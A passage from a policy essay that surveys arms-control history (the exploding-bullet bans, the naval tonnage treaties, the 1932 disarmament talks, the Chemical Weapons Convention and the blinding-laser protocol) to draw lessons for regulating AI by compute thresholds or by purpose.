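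American army lawyers still thought the Raufoss round was lawful. In September 1999 they reviewed the M82A1, a 12.7 mm sniper rifle, and found that its main purpose was to hit equipment. They accused the ICRC of prejudging the matter by calling it a problem of "exploding bullets" before understanding the ammunition. They also mentioned Norway's and other governments' export controls, apparently in response to worries that the rounds would spread to less careful users.

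At a 2001 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons in separate protocols, the ICRC asked the parties to reaffirm the old prohibition and act on it. The conference only noted the ICRC's report and invited governments to consider it and take whatever action seemed appropriate. Nammo's current catalogue, *12.7mm (.50 cal)-series*, still lists the Multipurpose round, along with a newer tracer version that the company advertises as having better penetration and a better fragment pattern.

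### Judging by design or by effect

The dispute was over both the evidence and what it had to prove. A design test depends on what the makers built a weapon to do, while an effects test depends on what it does in practice. Trobec reports that the military lawyer William Boothby considers design the only suitable standard, because it ties the rule to an army's purpose in acquiring a weapon. A government can also apply a design test before buying anything, by reading the specifications, and a few freak results on a firing range will not change the answer.

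The British military manual uses a strict form of this test. It forbids explosive ammunition designed solely for use against people, and allows rounds meant for vehicles and equipment even if they incidentally wound someone. The word "solely" leaves a large gap. The Russian bullet of 1867, which led to the 1868 conference, was sensitive enough to explode in flesh but could also blow up ammunition wagons, so it might have been lawful on a literal reading of the manual.

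An effects test closes that gap, since relabelling a round does not change the wound. But the same round behaves differently at different ranges and against different parts of the body, so someone has to choose the test conditions and decide how many explosions in a hundred shots are too many. No government has proposed a figure. The delegates of 1868 avoided this problem by banning all small explosive bullets, however easily they exploded. That was no longer an option once states had accepted explosive rounds against vehicles.

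### The rule today

The ICRC's present version reads in full: "The anti-personnel use of bullets which explode within the human body is prohibited." Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*, present it as customary international law, which arises from the consistent practice of states and binds even those that never signed a treaty. They find that it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. It does not include the old reciprocity clause.

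The sentence mentions no weight and applies only to bullets used against people. Boothby complains that it also leaves unclear whether the ICRC means bullets designed for such use, bullets that a soldier intends for it, or any that happen to explode in the body. The United States objected in 2007 that states had accepted a ban only on bullets designed to explode in people. In its view, troops could fire anti-materiel rounds at enemy soldiers when the situation required it. On Trobec's reading, the wrong lies in combining two sources of energy, because the bullet's impact is already enough to disable a man and the explosion adds only suffering.

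The law on expanding bullets is firmer, though it too has an important dissenter, the United States. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court made it a war crime to use them in wars between states, in nearly the same words as the 1899 declaration. The members extended this to civil wars in 2010, as Boothby describes. The United States, as Chas explains, denies in its military manual that customary law bans expanding bullets as such. The manual forbids only those calculated to cause superfluous injury, which is close to the general principle that the American delegates proposed in 1899.

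### Why part of the ban survived

Armies now use many small explosive projectiles, but no government openly claims the right to issue its infantry a rifle bullet designed to explode inside a person. Before the Hague conference, Ardagh wrote that the 1868 ban had held because the explosive bullet never became an important part of tactics. He thought that a limited agreement could last only if it did not affect who won a war, and that any wider one would fail once states found it in their interest to develop new weapons.

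Ardagh was looking for reasons to oppose nearly everything on the tsar's agenda, but later events mostly fit his account. When aircraft and armoured vehicles made small explosive rounds useful, the ban did not stop anyone from using them. It survived where a plain bullet worked just as well. Armies returned so readily to small explosive projectiles against new targets that the ban alone probably wasn't what had held them back. It may still have helped keep explosive rifle bullets unimportant, since the inventor Metford had expected every army to adopt them.

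The British retreat over the dum-dum is harder for him to explain. British officers valued the bullet and wanted it for war in Europe, but their government gave it up under a declaration it had refused to sign. The army lost little, because it still had an ordinary bullet that worked. Even so, military usefulness alone would not have predicted the decision.

Scholars of international relations have since offered another explanation, based on a comparison of explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers. Governments tried to regulate all three before armies had used them much in battle. These scholars argue that an early rule can be valuable even if it is narrow, badly drafted or cynical in origin, because lawmakers build new rules by analogy with old ones. An early rule should therefore be judged both on whether it controlled its weapon and on how lawmakers later used it.

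The 1868 declaration does well on the second count. Critics used it against the dum-dum in Parliament and again at The Hague, where the president of the commission pointed out that the new ban resembled language Britain had already approved. Its principle against needless suffering also underlies a later ban on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect and the US military's legal reviews of new bullets. Bombing is a less encouraging example. Governments also agreed in 1899 to ban dropping explosives from balloons for five years, but the ban expired and did not prevent later bombing. They did not adopt detailed treaty rules on air attacks against land targets until 1977.

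This argument risks being impossible to refute, since almost any rule will acquire some successor over a century. It is more convincing about principles than about numbers, because later lawmakers adopted the preamble's reasoning and the idea of a bullet that does needless harm inside the body, but none of the later rules described here uses a weight threshold.

If Ardagh's explanation is right, a numerical limit on a changing technology will hold only while states have nothing valuable to gain by crossing it. Once they do, they will cross it or reinterpret it, and a better-chosen number would make little difference. Limits on training compute have an additional problem, because more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows.

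If early law works mainly as a template, the number will still become outdated, but the rule can outlast it if people know what the number was for. The drafters of 1868 explained why needless suffering was wrong, and lawyers still use that passage. But the text did not explain that the 400-gram limit was meant to exempt artillery, so later lawyers had to reconstruct the reason before they could decide which small projectiles the rule should still forbid.

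## Naval tonnage limits and the 1932 disarmament conference

The states that joined the 1868 ban gave up little, because explosive bullets were of hardly any use in a European war. Battleships, by contrast, were among the most powerful and expensive weapons a state could own in 1921, yet the leading naval powers agreed to scrap many of theirs and cap the rest. Their agreement is the main historical case of limiting the amount of a weapon states may have.

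### The Washington treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922, hoping to end a costly building race. They measured ships by displacement, the weight of water that a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. The text, which His Majesty's Stationery Office published as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), set these totals:

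| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers. For new ships, the treaty defined the class as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. The totals capped each power's combined capital-ship tonnage, and the powers were to come down to them gradually as new ships replaced old ones. Britain at first kept 580,450 tons of ships that the treaty listed by name.

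The treaty also set limits per ship. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Under a cap on total tonnage alone, navies could still have competed on size by putting their tonnage into a few giant ships that outgunned everything their rivals had. At 35,000 tons each, the American and British totals allowed fifteen ships apiece and the Japanese total allowed nine. A power could instead build more, smaller ships within its total, and France and Italy expressly reserved the right to do so.

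The American list of ships to scrap had 28 ships, 13 of them still under construction. The navy had to remove a condemned ship's guns, ammunition and aiming instruments within six months, and in most cases sink it or break it up within eighteen. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

Ardagh, the British delegate at The Hague in 1899, thought that a limit could last only if it did not affect who won a war. A cap that holds countries to fixed proportions partly meets his condition, even for a decisive weapon. Each navy became smaller, but its strength relative to the others changed much less, and all saved money.

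### Building up to the limit

For warships smaller than capital ships, the treaty limited the size of each ship but not the number. A cruiser, a fast warship smaller than a battleship, could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and a navy could build as many as it could afford. Like the 400-gram line in 1868, the 10,000-ton line marked the edge of the class that governments had agreed to limit.

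Navies soon competed to build cruisers of exactly the maximum permitted size, which became the standard design. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*, a naval history, describes this race in "treaty cruisers" and a similar one in submarines, many of them designed for long range and high surface speed. France and Japan made particular use of the uncapped classes to compensate for their smaller allowance of capital ships.

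The United States and Britain tried to agree on limits for smaller warships in 1927 and failed. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, reports that the Americans wanted to extend the battleship ratios to these classes, with a limit of around 250,000 tons on cruisers. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade but could not afford that many large ones, so it proposed a separate class of 7,500-ton light cruisers with 6-inch guns. Even at that size, 70 ships would total 525,000 tons, more than twice the American figure.

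The American and British positions were both reasonable. The Americans wanted fewer, larger ships and the British wanted many smaller ones, so a single tonnage total could not suit both. In *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, Ford (2021), who had recently been the senior American official for arms control, cites the historian Dick Richardson for the point that both positions came partly from fear of Japan.

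They reached a compromise in London in 1930 by dividing cruisers into heavy and light. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on the website NavWeaps, gave the United States more heavy cruisers (180,000 tons against Britain's 146,800) and Britain more light ones (192,200 tons against 143,500). Japan received about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and an equal share in submarines. The three governments settled these figures by bargaining, and nobody had worked out how many tons of cruiser were dangerous.

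The London treaty also extended the definition of an aircraft carrier to cover carriers of any size. In 1922 the powers had defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards the carrier total. But every extension of the cap needed its own lower limit, and surface warships of 600 tons or less remained exempt. So did those of up to 2,000 tons that carried no torpedoes, had only a few light guns and could not exceed twenty knots.

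France and Italy did not accept the new totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so the other three powers added an escape clause. If an outside power's shipbuilding threatened one of the three, that country could raise its own tonnage after explaining why, and the other two could then raise theirs in proportion. The parties to the 1868 ban had protected themselves more crudely, by letting the whole rule lapse when an outsider joined a war.

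Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later along with most of the London treaty. Japan also walked out of the talks on a successor. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that kept limits on individual ships but dropped those on total tonnage. Italy, then at war in Ethiopia, refused to sign. Ford observes that the last agreements bound countries that had little fear of one another and left the powers they did fear free to build.

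### What outsiders could measure

Foreign observers could count large warships, since a battleship takes years to build and has to leave harbour to be of use. They could also judge a ship's length and number of guns fairly well, but they could not measure its weight.

Both treaties used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out the fuel was fair to countries whose ships had to cross oceans, but it made the figure hard to check. A cruiser 180 metres long and 19 metres wide sits only about half a metre deeper with an extra 1,200 tons aboard, and an observer could not tell whether the extra weight was oil or armour.

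Governments told one another the displacement and main dimensions of each new ship when they began building it and when they finished, but neither treaty provided for inspections. Some navies took advantage of this. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers, nominally of 10,000 tons, each displaced more than 11,000. Such cheating had limits, because a navy could hide an extra thousand tons in a cruiser much more easily than an extra battleship. Of the treaties' terms, outsiders could best check the total number of large ships.

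### Qualitative disarmament

Armies were harder to cap than fleets because they had no common unit like the ton. The commission that prepared the League of Nations' disarmament conference split nine to nine, with seven abstentions, on whether to limit land weapons directly, and proposed limiting spending on them instead. Ford reports that delegates argued over whether to measure air forces by engine power, the weight that aircraft could lift or the number of personnel, and that each tended to favour the measure that suited his own country.

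When the conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, a different idea, qualitative disarmament, attracted support. It meant abolishing the weapons most useful for attack and keeping those most useful for defence. If it worked, every country would be safer from invasion, and nobody would need to settle how many guns France should have for each German one. This was a special kind of qualitative limit, because whether the ban covered a weapon depended on the weapon's purpose.

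In April the American delegate Hugh Gibson moved that the conference abolish tanks, heavy mobile guns and poison gas, as the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion* reported in *PROHIBITED ARMS* (1932). According to another press report from that month, *10,000-TON LIMIT*, Sir John Simon supported the motion for Britain, saying it would remove the most aggressive weapons, but André Tardieu of France objected. Tardieu said the motion ignored enforcement and dealt only with land weapons, although a country's land, sea and air forces depend on one another.

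On 22 April the conference asked its technical commissions which weapons were the most specifically offensive, the most effective against national defence and the most threatening to civilians. In an exchange from the naval discussion that Time printed, the French delegate called Germany's new "pocket battleship" definitely offensive. His German colleague asked about the big ships that had blockaded German ports in the First World War, and the two were soon arguing about the invasions of 1870 and 1914.

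### Tanks

The Land Commission's report, in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), sets out three main positions on which tanks were offensive. A large group of delegations considered all tanks offensive because they made surprise attacks much easier. A second group would have included only tanks above 20 to 25 tons, since it regarded lighter ones as useful for scouting, counter-attacks and police work. France accepted no limit below 70 tons, arguing that only a tank of that size could assault a modern fortress.

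Each country gave a technical argument for an answer that suited its own interests. According to an American officer on the expert committee, whose explanation Gibson telegraphed to Washington on 31 May, the countries defeated in 1918 wanted to abolish every weapon that the peace treaties denied them. The officer said that France wanted no restriction on mechanised warfare and that Britain was anxious to protect its lighter vehicles. France's heaviest tank, the Char 2C, weighed about 69 tonnes. The American proposal to abolish tanks also suited the United States, which had oceans on two sides and needed tanks less than France did.

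Still, the French case was more than a pretext. A defending army also needs tanks, to drive out an invader who has broken through. The French delegates argued that tanks might help the defender more, because anti-tank guns are easier to place in a prepared position than to bring along in an advance. They added that the heaviest tanks could plug a gap in the line as mobile fortresses, so a tank's weight was a poor indication of whether it was meant for attack or defence. A tank may also need heavy armour to survive enemy fire, whether it is attacking or defending.

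Other delegations replied that tanks helped an aggressor more than a defender. Some pointed out that even light tanks could cross trenches and break through barbed wire, which alarmed countries with no anti-tank weapons. Whether a seven-ton tank was offensive depended partly on the other side's defences, so measuring the tank could not settle the question.

The commission also had trouble defining a tank. Its experts found no precise technical difference between a light tank and an armoured car. Some delegations thought it useless to ban light tanks because factories could convert tractors into fighting vehicles. Others considered this danger exaggerated, since a converted tractor would always be worse than a purpose-built tank. Poland wanted any ban on tanks to come with measures to stop countries from converting tractors or using tractor factories to make tanks.

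### Bombers and airliners

The Air Commission's members agreed unanimously that bombing from the air was a grave threat to civilians. But when some delegations suggested abolishing bombers, the commission found that it could not simply designate them by name, because several important countries used exactly the same aeroplanes in bombing and scouting units.

The commission then looked for a measurable proxy. A bomber has to lift bombs, so the delegates considered unladen weight, which is the aeroplane's weight without crew, fuel or military equipment. Eighteen delegations thought this measure sufficient. Twenty-one wanted to add engine power and wing area, because a stronger engine or a different wing could raise the load without changing the unladen weight. The eighteen answered that builders could easily alter engine power and wing area, and that horsepower had no satisfactory definition.

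Seven of the smaller powers, including Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands, surveyed the aeroplanes then in service and proposed two thresholds. They concluded that almost every aeroplane above 1,500 to 1,600 kilograms unladen was offensive, and that no aeroplane was offensive if it weighed under 600 kilograms and also had a small engine and small wings. They could offer no simple rule for the aeroplanes in between. Switzerland wanted the upper threshold set at 1,200 kilograms. Bolivia, whose territory lies at an average altitude of 4,000 metres, doubted that any figures could apply to aircraft taking off at such heights.

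Germany, which had no air force, argued that all military aircraft were offensive against a country without air defences. The commission rejected its amendment by 22 votes to 7. Nineteen delegations wanted the report to state that the aircraft most effective against another country's defence might also be the most effective for one's own defence. Twenty-two others voted to leave the sentence out, though none denied it was true.

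Even with a perfect definition of a bomber, a ban would have left countries with airliners that could bomb cities. The heaviest civil aircraft could lift about 27,000 kilograms, compared with 15,000 for the heaviest military one. Bombing a city required little accuracy because the target was so large, and the commission's technical study concluded that almost any aircraft with enough range could do it with gas or incendiary bombs. If every government had destroyed its bombers, the country with the most airliners could have become the strongest air power.

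Bulgaria argued that a country without an air force could hardly use civil aircraft in war, because it had nobody trained to do so. But a country that had just disbanded its bomber squadrons would still have had trained crews. Spain and Sweden were prepared to consider abolishing military aviation if an international body ran or strictly controlled civil aviation. The commission put off discussing such control. In June President Hoover proposed abolishing all bombing aircraft, and the conference did not accept this either, partly because airliners could be used as bombers.

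### Definitions and bargains

The difficulty of defining offensive weapons was only part of the reason the Geneva conference failed. The Versailles treaty had already forbidden Germany to have tanks or military aircraft, regardless of whether they were offensive. In 1932, Chancellor Brüning offered to keep the existing limits on Germany's "offensive" weapons if all other countries accepted the same ones. According to *France and the World Disarmament Conference*, the British and American leaders agreed that his proposals, which also included a larger German army, could form the basis of a settlement. France did not take them up. Germany left the conference in October 1933, after Hitler had come to power, and the talks petered out the following year.

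The delegates at Geneva discussed many numerical limits, from 25 and 70 tons for tanks to 1,200 and 1,600 kilograms for aeroplanes, but they had not agreed on what to give up. At Washington, governments had accepted ratios between their fleets, and the tonnage limits put that agreement into effect. There was no such agreement on tanks for a weight limit to put into effect, because France and Germany disagreed about whether France should have any.

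The naval cap had some value even though it moved effort into cruisers and submarines. A 10,000-ton cruiser was much weaker than a 35,000-ton battleship, and Britain would have wanted cruisers for its trade routes under any treaty. The powers also needed eight years to extend the cap to the classes it had left out. Developers under a limit on training compute could switch to methods the limit does not count much faster than navies could switch to other classes of ship, which had to be built.

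A definition by purpose can work. The naval treaties defined an aircraft carrier as a ship designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft, and this caused much less trouble than the word "offensive" did. A carrier needs a flight deck, which is easy to see and has little other use. Later bans on poison gas and blinding lasers also relied on purpose, with more success. A bomber was different because it carried a load over a distance whether an attacker, a defender or an airline used it. Many AI capabilities that people want to ban are dual-use in the same way.

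## Poison gas and blinding lasers: bans defined by purpose

The Hague conference of 1899 banned expanding bullets. In a separate declaration, the parties also gave up "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", which no army yet had. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as the ICRC titles it, closely follows the 1868 St Petersburg declaration, naming it as its inspiration and repeating its reciprocity clause.

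The word "sole" kept ordinary explosive shells, which also give off harmful fumes, outside the ban. It also exempted any gas shell with a second purpose. According to HistoryNet, the British government decided before the First World War that a shell containing an explosive charge and tear gas would be lawful. In October 1914 Germany added an irritant to shrapnel shells and fired them at British and Indian troops. Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, considers this technically within the rules and adds that the troops didn't notice the irritant. Tear gas shells fired at the Russians three months later were no more effective.

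The Germans then looked for another way to deliver gas. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, soldiers under the chemist Fritz Haber opened more than 5,700 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front. *Gas Warfare* (1914-1918-online) describes how the wind carried the cloud into the Allied trenches. A cylinder is not a projectile, so the attack fell outside the wording of the declaration. Tennant, a minister, admitted this in the House of Commons the following month, but argued that the declaration was obviously meant to ban spreading gas by any means (Hansard, 1915). Another Hague rule forbade poison altogether, and most lawyers thought it covered the attack, but some commentators read it as a ban on secret poisoning only.

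### From banning use to banning possession

After the war, some people still defended gas as more humane than bullets because, by the official count, only 6,062 of the 180,983 British soldiers gassed had died, about 3 per cent. Documents declassified later revealed that those figures left out whole categories of victims.

The Washington conference of 1921–22, which capped battleships, asked a committee of experts what could be done about gas. According to *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on the disarmament website The Trench, the experts thought it impossible to restrict the manufacture of any particular war gas, because industry was using more and more of several of them. Some wanted to limit quantities instead, but most considered this impractical too. The committee recommended only a ban on gassing cities and other large groups of civilians.

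The American delegation overruled its own experts and persuaded the conference to ban all use of gas in war. The resulting treaty failed, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 revived its ban, which covered only use, so countries could still make and store gas.

The League of Nations' technical committees developed the idea that later made a ban on possession workable. Under this idea, now called the general purpose criterion, a chemical's legal status depends on what its holder intends to do with it. According to The Trench, the criterion first appeared in full in the draft treaty before the disarmament conference of 1932–34, which also failed to agree on which tanks were offensive. The criterion is now central to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

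### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1993 convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects factories and oversees the destruction of old stockpiles.

Article II, which the OPCW publishes in full, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This covers chlorine, many medicines and substances that nobody has yet invented. All of them count as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are:

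- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that don't rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The convention starts from a very wide prohibition and requires the holder to have a lawful purpose, whereas the 1868 declaration left every projectile lawful unless it matched the description of the banned class. Types and quantities also matter under the convention because people can lie about their intentions. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, guidance from the Indian authority for the convention, calls them an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent test. For example, running a swimming pool can justify holding some chlorine, but not a thousand tonnes of it or chlorine in artillery shells.

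Inspectors cannot watch every toxic chemical in the world, so the convention has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that deserve special attention. OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2018) gives the criteria for each:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a high potential for use as weapons and little or no other use, such as sarin and sulfur mustard.
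- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have served as weapons, or could help to make them, but that industry may produce in bulk. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists phosgene, a gas of the First World War, and hydrogen cyanide among them.

Some entries in the schedules cover whole families of chemicals. The entry for sarin is a general formula that covers several variations, so a chemist cannot make a molecule that falls outside it just by slightly lengthening one part. The convention also bans weapons that use unlisted chemicals. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but a state that filled shells with it today would break the convention.

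The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms, explains when inspectors may come:

| Category | Subject to routine inspection | Minimum notice | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | None |
| Schedule 2 | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
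| Schedule 3 | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

### One chemical under the rules

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes and also a precursor of sulfur mustard, the blistering agent known as mustard gas. It belongs to part B of Schedule 2, and the detailed rules for this schedule are in the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. Suppose a dye factory uses 25 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year.

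1. The factory uses more than 1 tonne, so its government must declare it to the OPCW. The declaration gives the address, the building, the plant's capacity, the amounts and the purposes. A forecast is due at least 60 days before each year begins, and a report on actual use within 90 days of its end.
2. The factory also uses more than 10 tonnes, so it is open to routine inspection, at most twice a year. In practice, British sites in this schedule receive an inspection every three or four years.
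3. Inspectors check that the factory is not making any Schedule 1 chemical and that no thiodiglycol has gone missing. They may examine stores, pipes, control equipment and waste, and they take samples. If the records show 25 tonnes delivered but the dyes and remaining stock account for only 19, the company has to explain the other six.
4. The factory may export thiodiglycol only to countries that have joined the convention.

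A workshop using 900 kilograms would not have to declare anything, and one using 5 tonnes would have to make a declaration but would not receive routine inspections. Even the 900 kilograms would already be a chemical weapon if the workshop's owner intended to turn it into mustard gas, while a thousand tonnes meant for dyes would not be. The 400-gram limit of 1868 determined which projectiles were illegal, but these thresholds determine only which factories must make declarations and receive routine inspections. A badly chosen threshold would leave some sites unmonitored, but it would not legalize anything that should be banned.

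The convention also covers undeclared sites. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state. The accused state gets 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, count this power among those that made the agreements they studied effective. But no state had requested a challenge inspection when the UK government wrote its guide, so any benefit up to then had come from deterring violations.

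Inspectors can report a breach, but governments decide whether to punish it. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, and Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria.

### The campaign against blinding lasers

A military laser range-finder fires a pulse at a target and measures how long the reflection takes to return. If the beam enters someone's eye, the eye's lens may focus enough energy on the retina to destroy part of it. By the 1980s many armies used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and a few were developing lasers designed to damage eyes.

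Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by an ICRC lawyer involved in the campaign, describes four meetings of experts that the organisation held between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law. Opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed, much as defenders of gas had argued in the 1920s.

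The ICRC found this hard to answer at first. A laser could be aimed precisely and did not kill, and many officials doubted that the law limited the harm soldiers could do to each other in battle. In 1994 the ICRC sent out a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Medical associations, veterans and organisations for the blind joined the campaign.

Governments had already arranged a conference to revise the rules on landmines, and Sweden pressed them to leave room for other proposals. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers. The United States was the only country to openly oppose it at that month's meeting. Human Rights Watch reported that American military lawyers considered even deliberate blinding lawful.

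That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a sales leaflet that advertised it as a way to injure or "dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser, officially for detecting and jamming optical sights, that could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. The two products made it much harder to dismiss the danger as far in the future.

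In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry announced that the United States would prohibit the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently and support negotiations. In October the Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser, a programme worth about $250 million. The conference adopted the ban on 13 October 1995, as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

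When the ban on blinding lasers came into force in 1998, the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed, in a statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). This is nearly right, except that British warships carried a laser "dazzle sight" in the early 1980s, which Doswald-Beck calls the only blinding laser ever deployed.

### "Specifically designed" to blind

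The ICRC wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several governments would accept only a ban on a type of laser, so the delegates had to define that type. The United States proposed the wording "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", Britain preferred "primarily", and the Americans said the ban would cover a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the American meaning into the text, which covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

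This closed the gap that "sole object" had left in 1899. A laser designed both to blind soldiers and to measure distances is illegal. However, the rule still depends on what the laser was designed to do, so a range-finder that blinds someone by accident remains lawful. States must take all feasible precautions against such injuries, including training their troops. Britain and the United States had insisted that this duty fall on states, because they feared that soldiers using ordinary range-finders would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the delegates should worry about the potential victims instead.

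The exception for accidental blinding also covers lasers "used against optical equipment". This makes sense for cameras and electronic sensors, but a laser simply passes through binoculars into the user's eyes. Campaigners told the conference that this exemption was almost as bad as having no rule. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate, not accidental, which is the more natural reading of the text. A government that wanted to keep such a weapon could still appeal to the exemption.

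The delegates also included a number in the protocol's definition of permanent blindness. The loss of sight must be irreversible and seriously disabling, equivalent to vision of less than 20/200 on the Snellen scale. At 20/200, a person can see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that the scale measures blurring, as in a patient with cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. They kept the figure because some delegations wanted a way to establish violations and no other scale had international recognition. One delegation said its weapons designers needed the figure.

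The protocol bans only use and transfer. Ten countries wanted to ban production as well, but others objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

### Why states could afford the ban

Armies kept nearly all the lasers they valued. In his announcement, Perry called lasers "absolutely vital" for finding targets, measuring distances and communicating, and the protocol restricted none of these uses. Soldiers also had other ways to stop an enemy within a kilometre, including the rifle on which the American laser was mounted. A ban also gave each army some protection from blinding lasers, which were small enough to spread quickly, as Norinco's leaflet suggested they would.

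Arkin reports that by 1992 the US Army, Marine Corps and special forces had asked for small, lightweight lasers. When Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people, he was right only if he meant permanently blinding the naked eye, which was the part of the technology that states gave up under the protocol. Giving up the explosive rifle bullet in 1868 had been a similarly small loss.

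### What a model reveals about its purpose

In a Hoover Institution essay mainly about autonomous weapons, the military law scholar Lena Trabucco draws lessons for AI from the bans on expanding bullets and poison gas. She argues that the bullet ban was fragile because nobody enforced it, while inspections and public revulsion made the gas ban strong. This is too gloomy about the bullet ban, which armies have mostly kept to for over a century without inspectors. She also says that chemical agents, unlike AI, could be clearly identified and banned. That is true of sarin but not of chlorine or phosgene, which are ordinary industrial chemicals. The drafters of the gas ban faced the same dual-use problem and found a way to handle it.

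Defining the bans by purpose worked because chemicals and lasers leave evidence of their intended use. Inspectors can compare a factory's deliveries with its output, examine its equipment and ask why a company needs so much of a substance. For a laser, they can examine the design or read the sales leaflet. Trabucco points out that algorithms, by contrast, leave few physical traces.

A general-purpose AI model offers much less evidence of its purpose. The quantity test doesn't help, because a single copy can serve any number of people, a second copy costs almost nothing, and using the model doesn't consume it, so there is no missing material to account for. Testing the model may show what it can do, but not why its developer built it.

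A ban modelled on the laser protocol would probably miss an AI model with dangerous abilities that nobody intended. Engineers choose what a laser weapon is for, but such a model would not have been "specifically designed" for anything harmful. A rule modelled on the general purpose criterion would first treat every sufficiently capable model as suspect. The developer could then truthfully say that it had built the model for peaceful purposes, and the quantity could not contradict this, as it can for chemicals.

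The way a model was developed and sold can be better evidence of its purpose than the model itself. A developer who chose training data for weapons work, rewarded harmful answers or removed safeguards for one customer would leave records of it. Purpose is also easier to judge when a model is narrow. A model built only to design new poisons would, like a Schedule 1 chemical, have few lawful uses. Sometimes the harmful purpose is the user's and appears only after the model is on sale. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for signs of this in users' requests, much as a chemical firm can track its buyers, but it can't see what people do with the weights once it has published them.

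Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements on dual-use technology, including those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification. They suggest inspections, access to code and data centres, and chips that report unauthorised activity. Their best evidence is the contrast between the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, which both use the general purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, though a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991, with more than 50,000 staff.

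However, inspections might not have worked as well for biology as for chemistry. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small, legal sample, so inspectors can learn little about its plans from the amount it stores. The United States rejected a proposed verification protocol for the biological convention in 2001, partly because a cheating country could still have hidden its work at sites it did not have to declare. AI is closer to biology than to chemistry in both respects, since model weights are easy to copy and to hide. The outside world learned about Biopreparat from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992, who had worked there and knew what the laboratories were for.

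## Laws that restrict what software does

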